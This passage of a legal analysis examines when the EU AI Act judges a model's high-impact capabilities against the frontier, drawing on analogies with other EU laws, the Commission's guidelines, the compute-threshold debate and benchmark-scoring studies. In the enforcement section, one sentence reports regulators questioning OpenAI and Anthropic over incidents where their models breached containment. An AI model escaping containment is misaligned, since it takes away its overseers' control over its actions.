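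A supporter of the placement reading could say that A's provider deserves closer attention because it released a capability that was new at the time. That justifies different treatment during the first year, but not obviously afterwards. EU laws often treat identical products differently because of their dates, which the supporter could also cite. But most of those laws have a single cut-off, and the difference gradually disappears as older products wear out. The placement reading would create new pairs of unequally treated models for as long as the frontier kept rising.

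Providers could also exploit the placement date. If Model A's provider had delayed the European launch by eight weeks, the frontier would already have passed A's score, and A would never have had high-impact capabilities under the placement reading. The company could have sold A in the United States in the meantime. Under the continuous reading, the same delay would have spared it only seven weeks of duties. The compute presumption makes this harder, since a provider above the threshold still needs the Commission to accept its rebuttal, but the delay would strengthen the provider's case.

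### Four other laws that had to choose a date

Other EU laws also require comparison with a standard that can change over time. The Novel Foods Regulation, product liability law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Industrial Emissions Directive differ in how they set the date of that standard.

Companies need authorisation before they sell a novel food in the EU. Article 3(2)(a) of the Novel Foods Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2015/2283) defines a novel food as one that people in the EU did not eat to a significant degree before 15 May 1997 and that belongs to one of several listed categories. The first Novel Foods Regulation entered into force on that date, and legislators kept the date when they replaced that law in 2015. Chia seeds still count as a novel food, even though supermarkets across Europe now sell them.

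A fixed date works reasonably well for novel foods because whether Europeans ate a food before May 1997 doesn't depend on what anyone does later, although the evidence gets harder to find. Once the EU authorises a novel food, companies can sell it under the conditions of the authorisation, so it matters little that the food is classed as novel permanently. The entry-into-force reading of the AI Act would also produce a class that keeps growing, but systemic-risk duties continue for as long as a model stays in the class.

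The 1985 Product Liability Directive makes producers compensate people harmed by defective products even if the producers weren't at fault. Article 7(e) gives them a defence, called the development-risk defence, if scientific and technical knowledge at the time they put the product into circulation wasn't advanced enough to reveal the defect.

The Court interpreted the defence in *Commission v United Kingdom* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 1997). The Commission argued that British law had turned the defence into a test of whether the producer had taken reasonable care. The Court dismissed the case, but explained that the test is objective. It depends on the knowledge that was accessible when the product went into circulation, including "the most advanced level", and not on what the particular producer knew.

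That comes close to the placement reading of the AI Act, under which the standard is the most advanced level anywhere on the day a company first supplies a product. The judgment also suggests that courts can reconstruct a past frontier with the help of a rule on who must prove it. The accessibility requirement would be useful for the AI Act too, because it would keep a competitor's secret test results from counting against a provider. But the Court didn't have to choose a date, because Article 7(e) already contained one.

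The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends the period for which the state of knowledge matters. Under Article 11(1)(e), it matters when the manufacturer places the product on the market or puts it into service, "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". Article 4(5) defines control to include the ability to supply software updates, so a manufacturer that can still update its software can no longer rely simply on what people knew on the day of release. Letting manufacturers choose the more favourable time would defeat the purpose of the extension, though the word "or" might seem to allow it.

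The new directive also expressly covers software, so its definition of control fits hosted models, though it less clearly fits downloaded copies. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

Article 7(3) of the directive provides that a product isn't defective merely because someone later releases a better one. A supporter of the placement reading could cite this to argue that competitors' progress shouldn't change how the law judges an existing product. But Article 7(3) protects manufacturers from an extra burden, whereas under the continuous reading a competitor's progress relieves an AI provider of one. Article 17 ends the right to compensation after ten years in most cases, and the ten years start again if someone substantially modifies the product and puts it back on the market. The AI Act has no similar time limit,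 so a model that entered the class at placement could remain there indefinitely.

The new directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continued to apply to products placed on the market before that date. Neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap by changing the new directive's wording to "after 8 December 2026".

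**Data protection.** Article 32 of the GDPR requires companies to protect personal data with appropriate security, taking into account "the state of the art" as well as cost and risk. It doesn't specify a date, but the duty applies for as long as a company processes data, so the natural reading is that it means the current state of the art. Encryption that was adequate in 2018 may not be adequate now, even if the company hasn't changed anything. Breaches of Article 32 can lead to fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

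The GDPR's security standard is the closest match to the continuous reading. It is harsher in one respect, because progress by other companies can make a business's existing security unlawful, whereas progress by other AI developers can only release the provider of an unchanged model from its duties, apart from the exceptions above. If legal certainty permits the GDPR's moving standard, it should also permit the AI Act's.

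The analogy is limited because Article 32 of the GDPR governs how well a company must perform a duty it already has, and the state of the art is only one of several factors. Under the AI Act, the comparison with the frontier determines whether a provider has the extra duties at all. Companies can adapt more easily to a gradual change in encryption standards than to a sudden change in their legal status.

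The GDPR also shows that legislators can make a continuing standard explicit when they want to. Article 25, on building data protection into products and services, likewise refers to the state of the art, and applies both when a company decides how to process data and when it processes the data. Article 3(64) of the AI Act has no comparable wording on timing.

The Industrial Emissions Directive (Directive 2010/75/EU) requires large factories and power plants to base their emission limits on the best available techniques. Article 3(10) defines these as the "most effective and advanced stage" in the development of industrial activities, a superlative similar to the one in the AI Act. Techniques keep improving, but a factory doesn't have to continually reassess which is the best.

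Instead, the Commission publishes conclusions on the best techniques for each industry, under Article 13. Article 21(3) then gives national authorities four years to update the permits of existing plants in that industry and ensure that the plants comply. The directive's recitals suggest revising the underlying reference documents at least every eight years. The standard therefore changes in steps as techniques improve, and each step comes with a dated document and time to adjust.

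The drawback is that the official standard may be years out of date. Twelve years could pass between one set of conclusions and full compliance with the next, which would be too slow to be useful for AI models. But the method doesn't require such a long cycle. A list of benchmarks and scores that officials updated every six months would work in much the same way.

| Law | Provision | What the standard decides | Date rule | Closest reading of the AI Act |
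|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel Foods Regulation | Article 3(2)(a) | Whether a food is novel | 15 May 1997, permanently | Entry-into-force |
| 1985 Product Liability Directive | Article 7(e) | Whether a producer has a defence | When the product goes into circulation | Placement |
| 2024 Product Liability Directive | Article 11(1)(e) | Whether a manufacturer has a defence | Placement, extended to the period of control | Placement, becoming continuous while control lasts |
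| GDPR | Article 32 | How well a company must protect data | No stated date; the current state of the art | Continuous |
| Industrial Emissions Directive | Articles 3(10), 13 and 21(3) | Which emission limits a plant must meet | Periodic conclusions, with four years to comply | None; continuous in steps |

### What the comparison suggests for the AI Act

EU law has no default date for applying a moving standard. Legislators seem to choose the date to suit the problem they are trying to solve, so a court can't settle the timing question in Article 3(64) by pointing to general practice.

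The comparison counts against the entry-into-force reading. When the legislators wanted a permanent reference date for novel foods, they wrote it into the definition. It would be surprising if they had wanted one for AI models, whose capabilities change much faster than diets, but not stated it.

The same argument weakens the placement reading, because both product liability directives expressly name the moment of first supply. The European Parliament voted on the new directive and the AI Act on consecutive days in March 2024. The directive specified both placement and the period of control, while the Act specified neither. However, different committees and negotiators had prepared the two texts, so the contrast may not have been deliberate.

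Of the four areas of law, only data protection leaves its main standard undated and applies the current state of the art. This gives the continuous reading some support. But the GDPR standard governs how a company must behave, and the closest example of a classification rule, the one on novel foods, has a fixed date. None of the four laws moves a company in or out of a regulated class from day to day according to its competitors' latest products. Such a rule would be unusual, and a court might want clearer wording before concluding that the legislators had adopted it.

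Product liability law offers a better reason to distinguish between kinds of models. Legislators extended the relevant period because manufacturers can now change software after selling it. If the same reasoning applied to the AI Act, a provider's continuing control over a hosted model would justify assessing new versions as they appear. This would affect t1, the date used for the model's capability, more than t2, the date used for the frontier. It would therefore support the mixed case at least as well as the continuous reading.

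The Industrial Emissions Directive offers a possible model for keeping a moving standard without making providers track it daily. The AI Act already contains some of the powers this would need. Article 51(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to supplement benchmarks and indicators when necessary. The Commission could use them to publish a set of tests and a reference score that would apply until the next update. Providers would know where they stood between updates, and a court could consult a dated document in a later dispute. A delegated act couldn't change the definition in Article 3(64), so a provider could still argue that the published score no longer matched the most advanced models.

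The Act doesn't provide a compliance period like the four years for factories. An unchanged model wouldn't need one if the Commission raised the standard, since the model could only leave the class. But if a lower compute threshold brought in older models, their providers would have only two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission could avoid much of this difficulty by delaying when a lower threshold takes effect.

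## The Commission's guidelines and the debate over the threshold

The European Commission has not published a dated reference score, but it has explained how it would compare a model with the frontier in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. It released them on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the chapter on these models began to apply. The guidelines describe a frontier that rises over time and say that a model is compared with it when the provider notifies the Commission. They are closest to the notification reading, though they leave several cases open.

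### When a model enters the class

Under paragraph 27 of the guidelines, a model is in the class "from the moment" it meets either condition in Article 51(1). A model that meets the high-impact capabilities condition enters the class without a prior Commission decision. Taken alone, paragraph 27 fits the continuous reading, because a model could meet that condition at any time. But it covers only entry into the class, and the Commission doesn't explain there whether a model must keep meeting the condition to stay in it.

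In practice, a model enters the systemic-risk category when its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. According to a footnote in the guidelines, a provider currently has to notify the European Commission only if its model passes that threshold, or if it modifies another company's high-impact model so heavily that it becomes a provider too. The Commission also says on its AI Act Service Desk, a website that answers questions about the Act, that it doesn't expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or follow the safety and security rules unless it has designated the model.

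The Service Desk's reading is more lenient than the Act. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and it outperforms every model on sale, Article 51(1)(a) and paragraph 27 place it in the systemic-risk class at once. The Service Desk says the provider can wait for a designation. The European Commission's General FAQ calls the capability test the "compute threshold condition". The comparison with the most advanced models therefore matters mainly when a provider above the threshold tries to rebut the presumption.

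### The comparison in a rebuttal

A provider that contests the presumption often has to do so before its model exists. Under paragraph 35, it should submit what it knows at the time of notification about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities. This can include benchmark results forecast from, for example, scaling analyses, in which a developer typically trains several smaller models, measures how their scores rise with training compute, and extrapolates to the planned model. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe other features that affect capability, such as the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools the model is expected to use.

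All of this is evidence about the model's own capability, C(M, t1), where t1 may be months away. On the frontier, the European Commission writes in paragraph 38 that the level a model must reach "is expected to change over time" as capabilities increase and risks evolve. This is inconsistent with the entry-into-force reading but compatible with the others, because a rising standard can apply only to new models or also to those already on the market.

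Paragraph 38 also equates having high-impact capabilities with being "amongst" the most advanced models. A model can be among the most advanced without equalling the leader, so the Commission seems to allow some gap between the two, though it doesn't specify how large.

In paragraph 39, the European Commission describes its task as assessing whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification". For rebuttals, at least, this supplies the date missing from Article 3(64), because the standard is set as of the day the provider notifies (t2 is n). The standard rises from one model to the next, but the Commission tests each model against the standard on its own notification day.

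It is less clear what happens between notification and the decision. The European Commission says on the Service Desk that it may consider new information a provider submits after notifying. Suppose the frontier was 65 at notification and the provider forecast a score of 66. If the finished model scores only 60, the provider can submit the result, and its rebuttal may well succeed. But if the model does score 66 and a rival launches one that scores 80 before the Commission decides, the launch comes too late to help under the wording of paragraph 39. The provider could still try to cite it, because the Service Desk's answer doesn't limit the kind of information a provider can submit. A slow decision would then improve the provider's chances, although its duties would continue in the meantime.

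When a provider tries to rebut the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities, the European Commission will consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold and how strong that compute is as evidence that the model is among the most advanced. A total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP was better evidence of a leading model in 2023 than it is now, because the largest training runs have grown. The longer the threshold stays the same, the more rebuttals should succeed. However, the standard of proof is demanding, since the provider must present arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

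Under paragraph 40, a provider's own mitigations don't take its model out of the class, because the provider still has to manage the underlying risk. On the Service Desk, the European Commission describes a model with such mitigations as presenting "(acceptable)" systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues object to this result. Better safeguards therefore don't take an ageing model out of the class either. But the rule concerns only the provider's own measures, so a provider could still argue that society has adapted to its model. The reference to evolving risks in paragraph 38 gives that argument some support.

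### What can change after notification

What can happen to a model later depends on how it entered or avoided the class.

| What happened | Timing of the extra duties | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notified and didn't contest | Begin when the model meets the condition | No procedure for leaving |
| The Commission rejected a rebuttal | Begin when the model meets the condition | The decision may set conditions for a reassessment |
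| The Commission accepted a rebuttal | End when the provider learns of the decision | New notification if the facts change substantially |
| The provider failed to notify, and the Commission designated the model under Article 52(1) | Begin when the model meets the condition | No procedure for leaving |
| The Commission designated the model under Article 52(4) | Begin when the provider learns of the decision | Reassessment on request after six months |

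Under paragraph 42, when the Commission accepts a provider's rebuttal, the provider's duties end only when it learns of the decision, even though the model presumably lacked high-impact capabilities all along. The Commission evidently thinks that a model above the threshold needs a decision to leave the class, whatever its actual capabilities. If so, a rival's launch could never remove such a model from the class automatically. That would spare providers the risk of misjudging when their duties had ended, but it departs from the literal continuous reading.

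The duty to notify again, also in paragraph 42, can only bring a model back into the class. It applies if any fact behind an accepted rebuttal changes substantially, or if the original information proves substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

"Any of the facts" could include facts about other models. Suppose the Commission accepted a rebuttal for a model that scored 70 because the leading models scored around 90, and the providers of those leading models then withdrew them all. The facts behind the decision would have changed substantially, although the provider that made the rebuttal had done nothing. The Commission probably had changes to the provider's own model in mind, but the wording doesn't exclude changes to other models.

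### A model that falls behind

Like the Act, the guidelines contain no procedure for a model that entered the class through the compute presumption and later fell behind the frontier. Suppose the provider of such a model, Model A, notified the Commission without contesting the classification because A's forecast score was above the frontier. Neither paragraph 39 nor paragraph 47 covers A's later decline, because paragraph 39 refers back to the day of notification and the reassessment in paragraph 47 is only for designated models.

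The European Commission's list of what providers should submit through its secure platform, EU SEND, has the same gap, because it has no category for a provider whose model has simply aged. The list appears on the web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* and covers notifications, reassessment requests under Article 52(5), serious incident reports, safety frameworks and model reports, and compliance reports from companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice.

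Providers can request a reassessment after six months if the Commission individually examined and designated their model, but not if the model entered the class through a rule of thumb about compute, even though the rule of thumb is more likely to be wrong.

The European Commission partly addresses the gap on the Service Desk, where it explains that a decision on a rebuttal may reflect uncertainties in the information and set conditions for a future reassessment. For instance, the Commission might reject a rebuttal that relied on a forecast but agree to reassess the model once the provider had tested the finished version. This helps only providers that contested the presumption, and A's provider had no grounds to contest it when it notified the Commission. Some providers might file a weak rebuttal just to get such conditions.

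The gap may exist because nobody needed an exit rule in July 2025. The duties were about to begin, so no model had yet aged while subject to them, and the guidelines focused on how models enter the class. It seems less likely that the Commission wanted models to stay in the class once they had entered, unless it raised the threshold.

If A's provider now asked for the model to lose its systemic-risk classification, the Commission could apply the procedure for designated models by analogy. That procedure requires new reasons, and competitors' progress could count as one. Granting the request would amount to a continuous reading, applied one decision at a time. If the Commission refused, the provider could challenge the decision, and the question of when capabilities are judged might then reach the EU courts.

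### How much weight the guidelines carry

The guidelines don't bind the Court of Justice, and if the Court adopted the placement reading, paragraph 39 would be wrong. Until the Court rules, the guidelines matter a good deal because the European Commission says in paragraph 9 that it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission is unlikely to fine a provider for following them, and if it tried, the provider would have a strong argument that it was entitled to rely on them.

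The guidelines are weaker evidence of what the Act meant when the legislators passed it. The Commission wrote them a year later, after a public consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and advice from experts. It presented an earlier version to member states on 30 June, through the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings national governments together. That presentation doesn't show that the governments agreed with the text, and the Parliament, the other legislator, doesn't sit on the board.

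Accounts of the guidelines' status also differed. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says the Commission adopted them on 18 July. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) calls the July text a draft that the Commission would formally adopt after translation. The guidelines' title page supports the second account, because it says the Commission approved "the content of the draft" that day. The Commission has since published the guidelines in all 24 official languages.

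The Commission can revise the guidelines whenever it considers this necessary. It could therefore easily add an exit rule for older models, but this also means a provider can't rely on paragraph 39 for the whole life of a model.

### The dispute over 10^25

Governments were pressing the Commission to change the compute threshold while it was deciding how to apply it. Twelve days after the guidelines came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52(2) of the Act already contains one, so they presumably wanted a mechanism that was clearer or easier to use.

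These two groups could both support a higher threshold for different reasons. Raising it is enough if the aim is to relieve companies. If the aim is to identify the most capable models more accurately, a higher threshold works only alongside a way to correct its mistakes, because it would miss strong models trained with little compute and still catch weak ones trained with a lot. Rebuttal can only remove weak models that were wrongly caught, so the Commission has to designate the strong ones that were missed.

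Handling rebuttals also takes the European Commission more work than raising the threshold. Under the guidelines, it has to give reasons for every decision. Before rejecting a rebuttal, it must send the provider a draft decision and let the provider respond and see the file. That is manageable for a few models, but much harder if tens of them cross the threshold within a few months, as Bertuzzi expected in April 2026. A higher threshold would remove many of those cases at once.

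In July 2025, the Commission intended to brief member states on its plans at the board's meeting on 18 September. According to Bertuzzi, it preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, because it could change the number by delegated act. Legislators left the threshold out of the 2026 amendment, but no delegated act followed.

The threshold was still on the agenda early in 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that put procedural rules for enforcing the chapter on general-purpose models first and also included a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. Systemic-risk criteria had a lower priority, although it was uncertain whether this ruled them out for the year. The Commission apparently intended to reconsider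 the threshold before doing more work on those criteria.

By April, Bertuzzi was calling the threshold outdated because it reflected technology from two and a half years earlier. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update. Bertuzzi saw this as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies.

If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the rate Erben and colleagues reported, it grew 64 to 125 times (4^3 to 5^3) in the three years after the political agreement of December 2023. To keep the same position relative to today's models, the threshold would have to rise from 10^25 FLOP to between 6.4 × 10^26 and about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This rough estimate assumes that the threshold should follow the largest training runs rather than mark a fixed level of capability.

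The Commission has also faced pressure to enforce the Act more strictly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. This reliance on providers is a problem for any test tied to notification. The provider estimates its own compute, forecasts its own benchmark scores and knows best when it first learned that the model would pass the threshold. The Commission can't easily check that the notification was on time without access to the company's training plans.

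### The position in December 2026

The enforcement powers that the Commission gained in August 2026 include imposing fines and requiring corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, does this work. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, so the office evidently has a working idea of which companies provide such models.

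The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models breached containment. The Act's scientific panel, a body of independent experts, contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. These cases are unlikely to settle when high-impact capabilities should be judged, because both companies develop frontier models, and their newest ones would qualify as having those capabilities under any of the readings.

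As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no delegated act changing the threshold, no revised guidelines, no public list of systemic-risk models, no designation and no advice from the scientific panel on the threshold. The evidence for this is mostly the absence of such news where it would normally appear. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release from 30 July, refers providers to the existing guidelines and mentions no plan to replace them. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), an account of the board's November meeting, covers recent progress in AI capabilities, incidents and national implementation, but not the threshold. The board expects to meet again in early March.

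The scientific panel could eventually play a larger part, because it can send the Commission a qualified alert, a formal warning that may lead to a designation. But the Commission says it appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, and that in late November they were still defining their first projects, on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

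Official technical standards don't fill the gap either. The European Parliament's research service noted in October that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

The missing list would be the most useful source on how the Commission handles older models. If it included a model that newer ones had long overtaken, that would show that the Commission does not remove models as soon as they fall behind. If such a model disappeared from the list while the threshold stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the Commission had reassessed it. The Commission may already have applied paragraph 39 to real models, but it sends its decisions on rebuttals to the provider, so outsiders may not know.

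### Why a new number would leave the date open

A delegated act that changed the compute threshold would affect only the presumption of high-impact capabilities. It would not change the comparison with the frontier, so the date used in that comparison would remain unknown.

Suppose Model A's training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26 eighteen months after A's release. Before the change, the presumption keeps A in the class under either reading. Afterwards, the presumption no longer covers A, so its status depends only on the definition of high-impact capabilities. A then stays in the class under the placement reading but leaves it under the continuous one. Raising the threshold would therefore make the date of assessment legally more important for A.

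In practice, A's provider could probably stop performing the extra duties, since the Commission doesn't expect them for a model below the threshold unless it designates that model. But that is an enforcement policy, which the Commission can change and the Court doesn't have to follow. To keep A in the class by designating it for its capabilities, the Commission would have to decide which frontier to compare A with.

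The new threshold would only postpone the problem for models above it. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might be among the best when it is released in 2027 but far behind by 2029. Its provider would then be in the same position as A's provider is today.

The Commission could raise T regularly, so that older models leave the class in batches. This would resemble the continuous reading, but models would leave in order of training compute rather than capability. Suppose Model D took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, Model E took 3 × 10^26, and both score 70. Raising T to 10^26 would remove the presumption for D but keep it for E, although they are equally capable. E's provider would still have to rebut the presumption, and the Commission would again have to choose the date at which to measure the frontier.

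A delegated act that set a benchmark score could do more, because someone would have to choose which models to measure and on what day.

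## How the most advanced models could be identified by measurement

Officials setting such a score could build on a method that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose in their external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The method combines a model's benchmark results into one number and compares that number with a cut-off. They tried it on 33 models, with results as of February 2025.

### One score from four benchmarks

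A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and a model's result is the share it gets right. In a simple average of several benchmarks, a test on which models differ widely affects the ranking more than one on which they score about the same. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore rescale each result to show how far it lies above or below the average of the 33 models, relative to the spread of results on that test.

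They then use principal component analysis, a statistical technique that summarises many measurements in a few. With two tests, for example, plotting each model's mathematics result against its programming result gives a long, sloping cloud of points, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the other. Principal component analysis finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is its score. The method works the same way with four tests.

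For the four benchmarks in the study, Hobbhahn and colleagues arrive at this formula:

**Score = 2.60w + 3.27x + 2.30y + 1.98z − 5.25**

Here w is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, x its result on GPQA-diamond, y on MATH level 5 and z on HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. The 5.25 at the end sets the average of the 33 models to zero, so weaker models have negative scores. The calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4o looks like this:

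| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, with ten answer options per question | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard questions that can take an expert over half an hour | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest of five levels of mathematics problems | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

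The last column adds up to 6.23, and subtracting 5.25 leaves 0.98. The study gives 0.99 because it uses unrounded weights.

The line accounts for 69% of the variation among the 33 models, so the score leaves out almost a third of the differences between them. Two models with the same score can have quite different strengths. The technique gives the four rescaled benchmarks nearly equal weight, and Hobbhahn and colleagues expect that a plain average would produce much the same ranking. They suggest a simplified version, with scores from 0 to 1, for an authority that wants a method most people can follow.

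### Where the cut-off goes

In the inequality C(M, t1) ≥ F(t2), C is the capability of the model under assessment, calculated with the formula. For F, Hobbhahn and colleagues use the score of a reference model that the regulator considers just on the border of the class. They use GPT-4o as an example but call that choice arbitrary and leave the real one to the enforcement authority, which would weigh legal, policy and risk considerations.

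GPT-4o comes ninth in their ranking, so nine of the 33 models qualify. Other reference models from the same ranking would give quite different results:

| Reference model | Cut-off | Models that qualify | Distance to the next model below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 0.94 | 10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.78 | 6 | 0.44 |
| o1-mini | 2.53 | 3 | 0.43 |
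| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 | 0.27 |

With OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference, only that model and o3-mini qualify. The 33 models are the same in every row of the table. The measurement ranks them, but someone still has to decide how far down the ranking "the most advanced" extends.

GPT-4o is a poor place for the cut-off because the next model is so close. Mistral Large scores only 0.05 lower, a gap it could close by raising its GPQA-diamond score by 1.6 percentage points. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how sensitive their ranking was by adding random errors to the results. With a typical error of 2.5 percentage points on each test, the ranking barely changed: by the measure they report, about 9 of the 528 possible pairs of models swapped places. Such errors matter more for a legal test than for a ranking. If the errors on the four tests are independent, the resulting error in a model's score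 has a standard deviation of about 0.13. That is enough to bring Mistral Large in or to push out Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which is only 0.11 above GPT-4o.

A regulator could avoid most such disputes by putting the cut-off just above a wide gap between models, for instance at Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But new models can fill such a gap within three months.

Most providers wouldn't need to run all the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose screening models in steps, using thresholds they describe as illustrative. The first step excludes models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second excludes those that score below 40% on GPQA-diamond or below 45% on MATH level 5. In their own data, the first step removes 19 of the 33 models, and the second removes three more if failing either test is enough. Only the remaining 11 models need the combined score, which excludes two of them when GPT-4o is the reference.

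### Updating the cut-off every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the method every six months, including the benchmarks, the cut-off, the set of models and the instructions for running the tests. Each new cut-off should fall between the weakest model that still counts as one of the most advanced and the strongest that doesn't. They expect the cut-off to rise and say some models "may no longer be considered to have high-impact capabilities" as a result. Lowering the cut-off could bring models back in, but they consider this counter-intuitive while capabilities keep improving.

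They use GPT-4o as the example reference model for February 2025, but add that by July OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. The 33 models include neither of these, but they do include o1-preview, an early version of o1. Moving the cut-off from GPT-4o to o1-preview removes seven of the nine models that qualified.

This amounts to the continuous reading, applied in six-monthly steps. It is weak evidence for that reading, though, because Hobbhahn and colleagues don't discuss the alternatives. They quote Article 3(64) and assume that its standard rises for existing models as well as new ones. They also treat the method's suitability for classification under Article 51 as outside the study's scope. The study carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position, and its editors at the Joint Research Centre also distance themselves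 from its recommendations.

The same timetable would work equally well with the placement reading. The cut-off published in January would apply to every model placed on the market before July, and those models would keep their status when the next cut-off was published.

Recalculating the formula with newer and stronger models changes the averages and weights, so a score of 0.99 in one edition would not mean the same as 0.99 in the next. Under the placement reading, the authority would have to keep each edition's formula and results for as long as anyone might dispute a model's status. Under the continuous reading, someone would have to run older models on each new set of benchmarks, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model and kept no copy running.

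### Faulty results and tests that become too easy

The study's most obvious error is its ranking of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). R1 ranks 31st of 33, with a score of −2.66, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, ranks fifth. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 repeatedly reached its output limit before giving an answer. They call their data a proof of concept with many known failures and warn that they may not have found every special case.

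Other scores also seem to be wrong. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, also a reasoning model, scores under 3% on three of the tests and 80.5% on the fourth. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed with 8.3% on MMLU-Pro but 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview. The mathematics score is very unlikely to be real, and may be one of the few missing values that the researchers filled in statistically.

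These errors probably didn't distort the rest of the ranking much. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed 20 models at random, the order of the remaining ones stayed nearly the same. But a provider cares about its own model's position, and one badly chosen setting can move a leading model almost to the bottom, as happened with R1. A provider that wanted to stay out of the class could choose such a setting on purpose.

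As safeguards, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the authority prescribe exactly how to run each test, bar providers from training on the test questions, and use its own result if it gets a substantially better one with the same methods. They also expect companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputation. This deterrent works best for a new flagship model. Under the continuous reading, it would be weakest when an older model's status was in question, because a company has much less to lose commercially from a poor result for a two-year-old model.

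Benchmarks also stop being useful once the best models solve nearly everything, which is called saturation. The study treats a test as saturated when the three strongest models are within one percentage point of the maximum. None of its four tests was saturated in the February data, but Hobbhahn and colleagues thought HumanEval might no longer distinguish between leading models by May 2025, and that MMLU-Pro was close. Mislabelled questions make the problem worse because they lower the highest score a model can realistically achieve.

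A model that answered every question correctly would score 4.90 on the formula. In early 2025, o3-mini already scored 3.11. The leading models of late 2026 would presumably score just below the maximum, so close together that a few bad questions could decide their order. The results were already eight months old when the Joint Research Centre published the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues on 10 October 2025.

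The four tests also leave out much of what current models do. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend adding two benchmarks on which a model works as an agent, using tools over many steps: SWE-bench Verified, where it fixes faults in real software, and MLE-bench, where it builds machine-learning systems. Both are expensive, so they propose using small subsets. They didn't include either benchmark in their calculation, so the study doesn't show how much the ranking would change.

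### Training compute as a substitute

The other Joint Research Centre study, by Erben and colleagues, examines how to choose a compute threshold that identifies the most advanced models. They think the legislators probably chose 10^25 FLOP because it captured models at the frontier when they drafted the Act. That explanation fits an estimate by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, that GPT-4, the leading model for most of 2023, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

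The threshold has since become much less selective. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded it (the match with the 33 in the benchmark study is a coincidence) and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to capture roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number they think the authority could examine properly. They advise against using compute to track a fixed level of capability, because algorithms keep improving.

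Comparing the two sets of 33 models shows how rough the substitute is. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, almost four times the threshold, but it scores 0.52 on the benchmark formula, well below GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, under the threshold, but scores 1.11. The highest-scoring model in the benchmark study, o3-mini, probably also took less than 10^25 FLOP because it is small, according to Epoch AI.

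Outsiders often can't measure compute directly. Where a developer has published too little, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark results, so the estimate can't serve as independent evidence of capability. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen2.5-72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25, although the model's actual compute was below it. In its wider database, Epoch AI labels some estimates as reliable only to within a factor of 30. The Commission is in a better position because it can ask providers for their records.

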